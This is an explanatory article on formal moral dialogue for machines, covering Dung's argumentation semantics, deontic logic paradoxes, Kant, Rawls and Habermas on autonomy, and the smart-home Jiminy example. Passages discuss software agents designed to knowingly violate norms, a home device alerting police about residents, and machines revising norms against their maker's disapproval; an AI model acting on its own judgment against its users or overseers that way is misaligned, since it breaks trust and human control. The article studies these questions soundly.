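# Moral dialogue as collective decision-making for machines: argumentation and normative reasoning

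## What a moral dialogue is, and the concepts it uses

A moral dialogue is a procedure in which several parties, human or artificial, put forward norms and reasons and then decide what someone ought to do or which norms should govern them all. Logicians and computer scientists have formalized it, mostly for machines that act among people who disagree. They draw on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and on formal argumentation, the mathematical study of which arguments to accept when arguments conflict.

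A standard example comes from Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*. A family home has internal cameras and a system that checks the air for carbon monoxide and similar risks. The system detects clear signs of marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. It can either do nothing, alert the adults, or alert both the adults and the police. The parents hold that smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, that they should hear about it, and that once they know, nobody should call the police. The manufacturer wants to do good to its customers, which means not reporting them unless the law requires it. Under local law, a minor who smokes marijuana behaves illegally, and the police should hear of illegal behaviour. The teenager, who also has a say, holds that if the smoking is medical, nobody may infer that it is illegal. Liao, Pardo and colleagues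 (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, later replaced the house with a smart speaker whose recordings may reveal a danger to society.

Companies already face decisions of this kind. In June 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, identified a user's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The company considered telling the Canadian police, but judged that the case fell short of the threshold it had set itself (an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others) and banned the account. In February 2026 the user became the suspect in the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its threshold while a minister was warning of regulation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*, it promised Canada more flexible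 criteria, and one of its vice presidents said the company would have reported the account under them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that the company's global affairs team overrode recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims.

### Whose norms should the machine follow?

Letting one party decide is the simplest answer, but Liao and colleagues object that any party deciding alone would end up with rules that favour itself and underplay everyone else's interests. Each candidate does have some claim. A regulator can settle what is legal, a manufacturer has its liability and reputation to protect, and the residents have to live with the device. Enforcing the law strictly would not work either, because human legal systems leave some slack. Nobody prosecutes every violation, and few people would buy a device that reported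 all of them. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a 2016 seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues worry particularly about the manufacturer, which may impose one culture's morality on another by building in one moral code.

The maker also has a practical advantage. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, point out that an artificial agent has at least two masters, its maker and its user. The maker can monitor and modify the machine's internal operation, while the user can only observe and perhaps adjust its outward behaviour. So the maker decides unless somebody designs another arrangement.

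Counting votes would at least give everyone a say. Liao and his co-authors reject majority rule in both papers, because a bare yes or no from each stakeholder is too little to go on. The smart home makes the point well. The manufacturer's position is conditional: no report unless the law requires one. Whether the law requires one depends on the teenager's claim about medical use, and that claim depends on what the smoking was for. A ballot on "call the police" would record the answers and lose the chain that links them. (One can also vote on the arguments themselves, which brings paradoxes of its own.)

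The remaining option is an exchange of reasons. In the Jiminy design, named after the cricket who advises Pinocchio, each stakeholder has an "avatar" inside the machine, a set of norms from which the system builds arguments. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system that first looks at how the stakeholders' arguments affect one another, then pools their norms, and applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the given context only if both steps fail. Authority therefore remains as a last resort. Liao and colleagues also concede that argumentation does not always produce a single agreement, since two options can be equally justified.

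Exchanging reasons has not settled the original example either. Slavkovik and colleagues, two of whom worked on both Jiminy papers, still find it unclear what obligations a home device has to the authorities. They want regulators to take an informed position, and they favour a very high degree of privacy in the home.

### Choosing norms and deciding cases

In *Dialogues on moral theories*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018) formally define moral dialogue as the collective deliberative procedure through which autonomous agents decide on the moral theory governing their society. In their framework, a moral theory is a set of rules with a ranking of which rule prevails over which. The agents propose theories in rounds, and a choice function picks one proposal from each round. The paper defines a dialogue as moral if and only if its choice function is moral.

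In a wider sense that also covers the smart home, a moral dialogue is any collective procedure in which parties propose norms or reasons and a stated rule selects the outcome. A family quarrel about the police that ends when somebody gives up is not a moral dialogue in this sense, even though its subject is moral, because no rule selected the outcome.

Some philosophers will object that people discover moral rules, as mathematicians discover theorems, and that a fair procedure can pick a wrong norm. Governatori and colleagues anticipate this objection but treat it as out of scope. They take a contractualist view, in which the parties deliberate about the rules they are to live by.

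Choosing a society's norms differs from deciding a single case. The agents of Governatori and colleagues compare, for instance, packages of taxes, subsidies and penalties, and judge each package by how well everyone would fare under it. They give little attention to the circumstances in which someone will apply the rules. In the smart home, the norms are already in place when the smoke appears, and what to do now depends on particular facts, such as what the smoking was for.

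The tasks also differ in who takes part. Stakeholders cannot be on call whenever a device meets a hard case, so Liao and colleagues have each of them supply norms in advance. The "dialogue" then runs between these sets of norms, with no person present. Stakeholders can amend their norms offline afterwards, but they cannot change their minds partway through. This limited form of dialogue bears on whether the outcome is the stakeholders' own decision.

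### Norms, obligations and permissions

A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory or permitted, or makes it count as something else, under certain conditions. "If a child behaves badly, alert the parents" is a norm, and it holds whether or not any child misbehaves. An obligation arises when a norm's condition is met. For example, if a child misbehaves today, this house ought to alert these parents today. A party's or society's norms make up its normative system. Governatori and colleagues use "rule" and "norm" interchangeably.

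A permission makes something allowed, and these systems use permissions mainly to mark exceptions. For example, a therapist has a general duty of confidentiality, but is permitted to break it when clients threaten themselves or others. Counts-as norms classify things without commanding anything. A signature under the terms of an agreement counts as a contract, and a minor's smoking counts as illegal behaviour. Other norms then attach duties to contracts and to illegal behaviour.

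Most of these norms are defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but give way to an exception or a stronger reason. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. With defeasible norms, adding "the smoking is medical" to the house's information can remove the conclusion that the police should be told. For the same reason, two conflicting norms do not necessarily make a moral dilemma. As Liao and colleagues explain, a permission may create an exception to one of them, which removes the conflict. A moral dilemma is a conflict between obligations that nobody can meet together, and that remains after exceptions and stronger reasons are taken into account.

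Writing norms down as rules has a cost. Fisher and colleagues note that moral rules are often vague, depend on context and conflict with one another, and that no complete formalisation of common-sense morality exists. The alternative they discuss is to train a machine on examples of moral judgement. Training needs no finished theory, but it does need examples on which people agree, and the trained system may be unable to explain its choices. For a moral dialogue the lack of explanation is the more serious defect, since parties can only attack reasons that someone has stated. (They were writing in 2016, before language models that give reasons in prose.)

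### Which arguments stand

In this field, an argument is a chain of rules leading from accepted facts to a conclusion. When different parties' arguments conflict, some method has to resolve the conflicts. The Jiminy papers and Governatori and colleagues both use the method in Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung formalizes an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". He ignores what is inside each argument and considers only which arguments attack which, so each argument can be drawn as a point and each attack as an arrow.

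Three arguments from the smart home are enough to show how it works:

- A: Alert the police, because a minor who smokes marijuana behaves illegally, and the police should hear of illegal behaviour.
- B: The smoking is medical, so nobody may infer that it is illegal.
- C: An observation shows that the smoking is recreational.

C attacks B, and B attacks A.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. Dung calls a set admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The set {A} is not admissible, because B attacks A and nothing in the set attacks B, but {A, C} is admissible because C attacks B.

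Sets that people can accept together under a given standard are called extensions, and two standards matter most. The grounded extension is the cautious one. To build it, accept every argument that has no attacker, add every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeat until nothing new comes in. If F(S) stands for the set of arguments that S defends, the steps are:

F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, F({A, C}) = {A, C}.

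The last step adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}. Dung defines it as the least fixed point of F, the smallest set that F maps to itself. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Here the only preferred extension is also {A, C}, so both standards accept the argument for calling the police.

Now suppose that the teenager disputes the observation, so that B also attacks C. Every argument now has an attacker, so the cautious construction cannot start and the grounded extension is empty. The two preferred extensions are {A, C}, which contains the argument for calling the police, and {B}, which removes the reason for calling them and contains no other recommendation.

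Or suppose nobody disputes the observation, and the parents bring an argument D that the police should not be alerted, because the parents already know. A and D have incompatible conclusions and attack each other.

| Attacks | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| C on B, B on A | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| The same, and B on C | empty | {A, C} and {B} |
| C on B, B on A, A on D, D on A | {C} | {A, C} and {C, D} |

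In the middle row the parties disagree about a fact, which a doctor's letter might settle. In the bottom row nobody disputes what the smoking was for, but a moral dilemma remains, and the grounded extension contains a finding about the smoke but no recommendation. This is awkward for a machine, because if the house does nothing for lack of a recommendation, it has in effect picked one of the three options the parties were arguing about.

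Dung proves that every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be the empty set, as when the only argument attacks itself. The more common problem is having several preferred extensions. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper of the same title, gives a medical example. Guidelines favour one drug, a recent trial favours another, and experts disagree about whether the trial had enough evidence. Those four arguments yield an empty grounded extension and three preferred ones. The retrospective also distinguishes accepting from believing, since a person can accept a supreme court's decision without believing it. Likewise, parents whose argument loses need not believe that calling the police was right.

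Priorities can break a tie. An attack is a conflict between arguments, and it counts as a defeat if it succeeds once priorities are considered. If the legal norm outranks the parents' norm, D's attack on A fails and the grounded extension becomes {A, C}. If the parents' norm ranks higher, it becomes {C, D}. In their 2018 paper, Liao and colleagues broke the tie with a ranking of values that put legality first. Under one way of comparing sets of values, the house calls the police, but under another the two sides still tie. They took the ranking as given, and in a dilemma like this one, whoever supplies the ranking strongly influences the verdict.

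A moral dialogue requires parties with moral autonomy, the capacity to adopt, question and revise the norms they act on. Their norms, including any exceptions, have to be expressed as arguments, and the exchange needs rules about who may say what and when. A choice function then has to select an outcome, which may be a moral theory for a society or one recommendation for one machine. The selection has to give some weight to people's values and objections, and perhaps to their votes. Experiments are also needed to find out how well language models debate and mediate, and how a moral dialogue with a machine affects a person's own judgement.

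## How norms account for moral autonomy

The smart home is already autonomous in one sense. Governatori and colleagues quote the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings, who describe autonomous agents as acting "without direct human or other intervention" and having some control over their internal state. A house that detects smoke and calls the police without asking anyone fits this description. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, a review of the dispute over whether machines can be moral agents, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) note that people who talk about autonomous weapons mean much the same thing.

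Moral autonomy concerns the norms an agent acts on. The house could run for years without intervention and never question its reporting rule, while a hospital patient who needs help with almost everything can still question and revise the norms she lives by. The opposite of moral autonomy is heteronomy, acting on norms that someone or something else has imposed.

### Giving oneself the law

Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), calls autonomy of the will the supreme principle of morality and heteronomy the source of all spurious principles. He thought earlier philosophers had seen that duty binds people to laws but had missed that these laws are both universal and of people's own making, according to the paragraph summaries in *Foundation of the Metaphysic of Morals*, another English edition of the book. A parent who wants every household except his own to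 report drug use has a preference rather than a law, because he does not will the rule for everyone.

In *On Moral Principles*, an extract from the same book, Kant writes that only rational beings act "according to the conception of laws", which is what he means by having a will. Unlike a stone, which falls without any idea of gravity, his agent must therefore be able to represent a rule, ask whether everyone could follow it, and act on it because it passes that test.

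The most demanding condition concerns the agent's reason for acting. Kant distinguishes the categorical imperative, which commands without conditions, from hypothetical imperatives, which command an action "only as means to another purpose" (Lumen Learning, *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*). Parents who report their son to avoid a fine are following a hypothetical imperative, and they would lose their reason to report him if the state abolished the fine.

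In *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant uses a related contrast to separate morality from law. He explains that an external legislator can lay down juridical duties but not ethical ones, because ethical duties include having a certain purpose. For example, the state can make parents hand over the marijuana but cannot make them care about their son. Governatori and colleagues rely on this tradition when they describe law as the domain of heteronomy, where norms bind through external factors, typically coercion.

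The line between legal and moral norms is not so clear. Willaschek argues in *Why the Doctrine of Right does not belong in the Metaphysics* that Kant failed to fit his divisions of duty into one coherent system. People can also make a legal norm their own, for example by keeping a contract that no court would enforce. Whether a norm is heteronomous for a person seems to depend less on who wrote it than on why that person follows it. This supports the case for moral dialogue, since hardly anyone in the smart home invented the norms they bring to the dialogue.

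### Choosing rules for everyone

Rule utilitarians ask what would happen if everyone followed a norm, and they favour the norms that would produce the most utility. Even if a single call to the police would help this teenager, a rule utilitarian has to consider a world in which every home device makes such calls. Many families would then unplug their sensors, and some would miss a carbon monoxide leak. The economist John Harsanyi linked this approach to rational choice theory. The philosopher Richard Brandt assessed whole moral codes and took into account the burden of teaching people to live by them.

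Such an agent must predict the effects of general compliance and weigh one person's gain against another's loss. It must also follow the rule even when breaking it would do more good.

None of this requires the agent to have helped choose the rule. A planner with good enough data could work out the best code and give it to everybody, and this would meet the theory's requirements. Harsanyi did give individuals a role, since he held that what is good for a person depends on that person's own preferences. The rules are then judged by people's preferences, but people don't necessarily choose the rules themselves.

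In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls has people choose the principles themselves from an "original position". They are rational and know a great deal about the world, but a "veil of ignorance" hides from them who they are. Rawls had the basic institutions of a society in mind, but the same idea can be applied to the smart home. The parties would choose a reporting rule without knowing whether they will turn out to be the teenager, a parent or the police officer, so none of them could tailor the rule to suit themselves. Rawls saw this as an interpretation of Kant, because the principles people choose in this position do not depend on their particular advantages.

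Rawls's agents must reason behind a veil of ignorance, without using what they know about themselves, and then keep to the result even when they learn that it disadvantages them. Software can easily do the first part by withholding the variable that records whose avatar an agent is, but keeping to the result is harder. The veil also does not determine the result by itself. Harsanyi reasoned from a similar position of ignorance, assumed an equal chance of being anybody, and concluded that the agents should maximize average utility. Rawls's parties are more cautious and protect whoever ends up worst off.

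Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, everyone has the same information and the same reasons, so one person could reason for all of them. Jürgen Habermas objected to this. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in rational discourse, and he wanted that discourse to actually take place. Participants must be able to give reasons when asked, see the matter from the others' positions, and change their minds because of an argument rather than a threat.

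Of these accounts, Habermas's is the closest to a moral dialogue, but it leaves open what to do when people still disagree after enough discussion. A moral dialogue has a stated rule for settling this. Habermas's principle is a standard for judging the outcome, and the outcome the rule selects may not meet that standard.

### Software that can break a norm

Computer scientists have built a more modest set of abilities into software. Early designs treated norms as hard constraints. For example, two robots approaching each other would both keep left because their programs allowed nothing else. The constraint acts on such robots much as gravity acts on Kant's stone, since they cannot recognise a norm or deliberate about it.

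By the late 1990s, designers of "deliberative normative agents" were representing norms explicitly. Such an agent can learn of a norm from other agents and decide whether to adopt it. An adopted norm influences which goals the agent generates and which plans it selects. The designers also wanted agents to be able to violate a norm knowingly, since an intelligent violation is sometimes useful.

A common way to account for moral autonomy is to keep an agent's obligations separate from its desires. In the BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) architecture, an agent may want a cigarette after dinner and also have an obligation not to smoke in restaurants. If a designer stored both in one place, the agent would hold a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Storing them separately lets the agent compare the two and choose. The agent is socially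 responsible if it ranks obligations higher and an egoist if it ranks desires higher.

Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, want agents that respect norms but deviate when following them blindly would make things worse. They use Habermas's theory of communicative action to explain what a justified deviation involves. The agent makes three kinds of claims, which they call objective, subjective and practical. In the smart home, an agent that declined to alert the parents might have to defend its reading of the sensors, the sincerity of its stated aim, and the rightness of staying silent. It is unclear what sincerity would mean for a household device.

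These designs leave out most of what Kant meant by legislation. BOID agents cannot generate their own obligations, which come from a "society" that the model barely describes, and the designer sets how obligations rank against desires. Psychologists and sociologists distinguish coercion from internalisation, the process by which people, mostly in childhood, come to feel that a norm binds them. A store of obligations does not model that process. Many agents in this tradition also adopt norms only when doing so serves their goals, so every norm they follow is a hypothetical imperative.

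The agents of Governatori and colleagues do more, because they propose norms for their whole society and can replace the ones they have. But they cannot revise the standard by which they judge norms, because the utilities that score each proposal and the choice function that selects among them are fixed before the dialogue starts.

### A machine whose norms someone else supplied

Some philosophers think this dependence disqualifies any machine. Deborah Johnson, whose work Behdadi and Munthe discuss, argues that computer systems will always be products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, however independently they behave. She holds that any intentionality they have comes from their designers. If she is right, the agents in a formal moral dialogue only follow rules that somebody set when writing the utility function.

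The usual reply is that people don't choose their own starting point either. Parents give a child her DNA and years of instruction, and people still treat the grown child's actions as her own. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders add that software seldom reflects one clear intention. Teams write it, often from components whose origin nobody has checked, and programs may adapt after release or interact in ways no one foresaw. If a machine can modify its rules through experience and reasoning, other writers would call it only "weakly programmed." Behdadi and Munthe conclude that a condition strict enough to exclude machines merely for having a designer would also exclude people.

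That reply succeeds against the claim that origin alone settles the matter. It does less against Grodzinsky and colleagues, whom Behdadi and Munthe quote as holding that the designer's constraints remain a major factor in how an agent changes, even when nobody can discern the original intentions any longer. Upbringing also ends, and parents cannot directly edit an adult's preferences, whereas a machine's maker often keeps that power for as long as the machine runs.

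To judge whether a machine is morally autonomous, it is better to ask whether it can reject or revise its initial norms and utilities for reasons, and whether the revision would survive its maker's disapproval, than to ask where those norms and utilities came from. The avatars in the Jiminy design fail this test because only the stakeholders can amend their norms. It is not obvious that anyone should want a household device to pass it.

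### The party who loses

Suppose the teenager argues against a reporting rule, but the dialogue selects it anyway and the house applies it to him. He is then living under a law he did not give himself, although the other parties may have given it to themselves.

A follower of Rawls would answer that the teenager would have accepted the rule behind the veil of ignorance. This answer is weak because it does not show that he did accept the rule. He may also reasonably doubt what he would have chosen, since Rawls and Harsanyi chose different principles from similar positions.

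A more promising answer is that the dissenter accepted the procedure. People often agree to a way of deciding before they know who will win, and see themselves as party to the result even when they lose. This answer is stronger if the dissenter really did agree, and stronger still if he can reopen the question. Habermas regards a majority decision as a pause in a discussion that the minority may later resume with better arguments. The dialogues of Governatori and colleagues end only when nobody proposes another theory, so a dissenter can keep proposing theories, although the choice function may reject each one.

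The rule also binds only the teenager's conduct. He can follow it while thinking it wrong and saying so, which leaves his capacity to question norms intact. But the objection is correct about this norm. If he obeys only because the house will otherwise report him, he acts heteronomously, even if the procedure was fair. Kant asked for more than collective self-government gives the losers, which is a say and perhaps another chance.

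### Deciding and discovering

If people discover moral rules as mathematicians discover theorems, a dialogue that decides on those rules seems misconceived, or at least needs a different way of selecting its outcome. Most of the choice functions in the 2018 framework rank moral theories roughly by how well each participant would fare under them, and mathematicians do not judge whether a proof is valid that way.

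One answer is that there is no independent moral fact for the dialogue to miss. For Habermas, the fact that those affected could accept a norm in discourse is what makes it valid. A more modest answer is that there may be moral truths, but people who disagree about them still need common rules in the meantime, because the house has to act tonight. Someone who believes in moral truths can accept this second answer and even welcome the dialogue as a way to catch mistakes, but she will treat its outcome as evidence that the norm is right, not as what makes it right.

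The difference shows when a procedure goes badly wrong. A society of slave owners could hold an orderly dialogue and adopt slavery. Someone who believes in moral truths would say that they made a mistake. Habermas can say so too, because the norm affects the people they enslave, who could not accept it. He has more trouble with infants and animals, who cannot take part in any discourse. The same gap is more obvious in the framework of Governatori and colleagues, which records utilities only for the agents in the society and for the group as a whole. A being outside that set affects the choice of theory only if one of the agents cares about it.

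Governatori and colleagues may be moving towards the view that agents discover moral rules. They plan to extend their framework to the theory of the ideal observer, on which a moral judgement is well founded if fully informed agents accept it on the basis of rational arguments. They hope to prove this equivalent to a choice of rules by infinitely many agents who know everything, and agreement among such agents would look a lot like discovery.

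### Can a machine be a moral agent?

Whether a machine could take part in a moral dialogue in its own right depends partly on what moral agency requires. Behdadi and Munthe sort the debate into two camps. On the "standard view", moral agents need rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness (there must be something it is like to be them). Johnson, who holds this view, argues that an action must come from the agent's own beliefs, desires and other mental states, which together form its reason for acting. She thinks machines have no such states, so their behavior never counts as action.

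Floridi and Sanders represent the "functionalist" camp, which looks only at what an entity does. They require that the entity interact with its environment, be able to change its own state without an immediate outside stimulus, and be able to alter how it does so based on its interactions. A house that learned from its residents' reactions which alerts to send would probably qualify. Some readers will see this as support for artificial moral agency, and others as a sign that the conditions are too weak.

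Defenders of the consciousness requirement make two main arguments. The first is that competent moral judgement needs compassion and a felt grasp of what matters, so a machine that matched the best human decisions would still not be making them for the right reasons. The second is that it is pointless to praise or blame something that feels neither pride nor remorse. Functionalists reply that nobody observes another person's consciousness directly, so people attribute moral agency to one another based on behaviour, and they see no reason to require more of machines.

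That answer does not quite establish functionalism, because one can require consciousness for moral agency and still treat any machine that behaves like a moral agent as if it were one, as the philosopher Johansson proposes. Behdadi and Munthe find that this "as if" approach gives functionalists most of what they want in practice without redefining moral agency.

Another proposal, from Anderson and Anderson (2007), separates doing right from being responsible. It requires only that a machine perform the correct action and justify it by citing an acceptable principle that it is following. This looked demanding in 2007, but language models now produce such justifications on request. Because a fluent justification is poor evidence of what produced the action, nearly all the difficulty now lies in showing that the machine is following the principle it cites.

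The dispute matters more for some accounts of norm choice than for others. Kant requires an agent to act on its conception of a law, which a functionalist description may never capture. A rule-utilitarian agent mainly has to predict the consequences of rules, compare them and follow the best rules, which a machine might do without any inner life.

Behdadi and Munthe think that the debate gives little practical guidance, and they would instead ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency. They also suggest that, if in doubt, it is better to treat something as a moral agent when it is not one than to exclude a real one. The drawback of this precaution, as they point out, is that perhaps nobody is to blame if a machine causes a wrong but cannot bear responsibility for it, and its maker could not have predicted the wrong. Several writers would close this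 "responsibility gap" by dividing responsibility among designers, users and investors, but one version of the proposal requires these people to agree to take it on. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame for a mistaken call to the police would have a strong reason to describe its house as a moral agent.

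## From norms to arguments: obligations, permissions and exceptions

A machine can join a formal moral dialogue only if its norms are in a language with rules of inference. Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the textbook choice, but it doesn't handle moral dilemmas well, or duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. Formal work on moral dialogue mostly treats norms as rules for building arguments instead.

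### Standard deontic logic and dilemmas

McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, an overview of the field, trace SDL to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. He claimed that obligation and permission are related in the same way as necessity and possibility. Something is possible if its opposite is not necessary, and an act is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. If Op stands for "it ought to be that p" and Pp for "it is permitted that p", the two main axioms are:

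- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → Pp

Under axiom K, if p is obligatory and p ought to lead to q, then q is obligatory. Under axiom D, everything obligatory is permitted, which is equivalent to ¬(Op ∧ O¬p): p and ¬p can't both be obligatory. SDL leaves out the principle that whatever is necessary is true. For obligations, that principle would mean that whatever ought to happen does happen, but people often fail to do what they ought to do. In the usual interpretation, every situation has at least one ideal alternative, in which things go as the norms require, and something is obligatory in a situation if it holds in all of that situation's ideal alternatives.

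Suppose a counsellor's professional code forbids her to disclose what a client told her, while the law requires her to disclose it. If d stands for disclosing, SDL represents her situation as Od ∧ O¬d. D makes this a contradiction, so once her dilemma is stated in SDL, any conclusion follows, even one unrelated to disclosure.

Some people would defend axiom D of deontic logic, which rules out conflicting obligations. *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2018) describes a view on which norms exist to direct behaviour, so two demands that nobody can meet together cannot both be obligations. The paper associates this view with Kant and the opposite view with Sartre. But even if Kant is right about real obligations, a machine that receives norms from several sources will receive conflicting ones, and its logic has to represent the conflict before anyone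 can resolve it.

Dropping D does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that a single dilemma would then make everything both obligatory and forbidden. Od and O¬d together entail O(d ∧ ¬d). Since d ∧ ¬d implies every statement, K then makes every statement obligatory, including that the counsellor repaints the clinic and that the counsellor does not.

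### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a problem that involves no dilemma at all. It consists of four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies when someone violates another obligation. Apologies, fines and repairs depend on such obligations. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

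With g for going and t for telling, the most literal translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. The contradiction takes three steps:

- From Og and O(g → t), axiom K gives Ot.
- From ¬g and ¬g → O¬t, ordinary logic gives O¬t.
- Axiom D rules out Ot ∧ O¬t.

Rewriting either conditional makes it a logical consequence of another sentence, even though somebody had to lay it down as a separate norm. If the second sentence becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because in classical logic a conditional with a false condition is true. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og.

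The trouble comes from detachment, the step from a conditional norm to an unconditional obligation. Factual detachment applies when the condition is true. Jones is not going, so he ought not to say that he is. In deontic detachment, the condition only has to be obligatory. Jones ought to go, so he ought to say that he is going. SDL allows both, and there are good examples to support each. Pigozzi and van der Torre observe that if Jones does not tell his neighbours today, the ideal outcome can no longer be achieved, which supports deontic detachment. Against it, they cite an example from the philosopher John Broome. You ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. It hardly follows that someone who never exercises ought to eat heartily.

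Several logicians keep both kinds of detachment and separate their results. On one proposal, Jones has an ideal obligation to tell and an actual obligation not to tell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that Jones still needs to know which obligation to act on. On another proposal, deontic detachment works until it is settled that Jones will not go. Deciding to stay at home does not settle this, because he could still change his mind. Timing does not help with the "gentle murderer", who ought not to kill his mother but, if he does kill her, ought to do it gently, because he violates the first duty and comes under the second at the same moment. SDL then derives that he ought to kill her, because killing gently implies killing.

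McNamara and Prakken also report Donald Nute's suggestion that deontic detachment holds only by default and lapses when there is evidence of a violation. His suggestion is closest to the argumentation approach.

### Building arguments from rules

Norms may also fit SDL poorly for a deeper reason. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) quotes the logician David Makinson, who holds that "it makes no sense to describe norms as true or as false." A statement that the counsellor has a duty of confidentiality can be true, but the rule that gives her the duty is more like an instruction. The paper tries to save the modal approach by treating norms as constraints on which possible worlds are acceptable. Makinson instead took norms out of the logical language and made them rules that take facts as input and produce obligations as output.

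Governatori and colleagues build arguments from such rules, which have the form ψ₁, …, ψₙ ⇒ φ. Applying a rule to arguments for ψ₁ to ψₙ gives an argument for φ, with the earlier arguments as its subarguments. An argument B attacks an argument A if B's conclusion is the opposite of the conclusion of A or of one of A's subarguments. The attack fails if the last rule of the attacked part outranks the last rule of B. The successful attacks are the arrows of a Dung graph, and the conclusions of the arguments in its grounded extension are justified.

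Liao and colleagues follow the same pattern with three kinds of norm. Regulative norms impose obligations, permissive norms grant permissions, and constitutive norms, or counts-as norms, turn brute facts (a signature) into institutional facts (a contract). The philosopher John Searle compared constitutive norms to the rules of chess, which create the game as well as regulating it. Constitutive norms depend on context, since a signature on a blank sheet of paper is not a contract. Pigozzi and van der Torre write the resulting arguments as triples such as (signature, contract, payment). The middle term gives the reason for the obligation, which an opponent can attack.

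The kinds have a fixed order of priority:

- Arguments for brute facts defeat arguments for institutional facts and for obligations.
- Arguments for institutional facts defeat arguments for obligations.
- Arguments for permissions defeat arguments for obligations.

To prevent wishful thinking, facts take priority over obligations. If a client has a gun that he ought not to have, letting the duty defeat the observation would make the system conclude that he is unarmed. Liao and colleagues also do not apply constitutive norms to things that merely ought to happen. An example from Pigozzi and van der Torre shows why. An eligible student ought to pay the tuition fee, and paying it counts as being self-funding, but it does not follow that she ought to be self-funding, because she might have a grant.

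Permissions take priority over obligations because they encode exceptions. There would be no reason to state an exception if the general duty could defeat it. The legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin noted a related use of permissions. Once a higher authority permits something, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it.

Bulygin's point also shows that the fixed order is too crude. A clinic's internal permission to share notes should not defeat a statute that forbids sharing them, but under the order above it does. The Jiminy's rules about which stakeholder takes precedence do not correct this, because they only re-rank arguments of the same kind. Pigozzi and van der Torre give each norm its own numerical priority, so a strong prohibition can beat a weak permission.

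Jones's case no longer produces a contradiction. Suppose the facts are that his neighbours need help and he does not go. The first norm yields an argument that he ought to go, but the fact that he does not go defeats it. The second norm does not apply, because its condition is not a fact and Liao and colleagues do not let one obligation trigger another norm. The third norm yields the only surviving obligation, that he ought not to tell them he is coming.

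This solution has two drawbacks. First, the obligation to go disappears from the output, although Jones has violated it. Liao and colleagues reply that the obligation remains in force but can no longer guide immediate action. Second, while Jones can still go, the system recommends going but makes no recommendation about telling the neighbours, because that conclusion needs deontic detachment. A device that relied on this system to plan ahead would miss preparatory duties unless someone added them separately.

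### The counsellor's decision

Suppose a client tells the counsellor during a session that he will make his brother pay for what he did. She has three norms:

- n1 (regulative): do not disclose what a client says in a session.
- n2 (constitutive): saying that you will make someone pay counts as a threat.
- n3 (regulative): if a client makes a threat, disclose it.

Together with the facts, they give three arguments:

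- T: The client said he would make his brother pay, so he made a threat.
- C: He said it in a session, so the counsellor ought not to disclose it.
- W: He made a threat, so she ought to disclose it.

C and W have opposite conclusions and attack each other. Nothing attacks T. The table shows what follows under different assumptions. It omits the brute facts, which belong to every extension. P is a further argument from the permissive norm n4, which allows a counsellor to disclose threats.

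| Norms | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | The counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1, n2, n3, no ranking | {T} | {T, C} and {T, W} | faces a dilemma |
| n1, n2, n3, with n3 above n1 | {T, W} | {T, W} | ought to disclose |
| n1, n2, n3, with n1 above n3 | {T, C} | {T, C} | ought not to disclose |
| n1, n2, n4 | {T, P} | {T, P} | may disclose or stay silent |
| n1, n2, n3, n4, no ranking | {T, P, W} | {T, P, W} | ought to disclose |

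Without a ranking, both attacks succeed, and the grounded extension contains an argument that there was a threat but none about what to do. If n3 ranks above n1, C's attack on W fails because C's last rule is weaker than W's, while W still defeats C.

On its own, the permission removes the duty of confidentiality without putting another duty in its place, so the counsellor may use her judgement. When there is also a duty to disclose threats, P defeats C, the only attacker of W, which resolves the dilemma without ranking the two duties. The parties often find this easier to agree on than a ranking, since they only have to accept an exception for threats and can leave open whether safety matters more than confidentiality in general.

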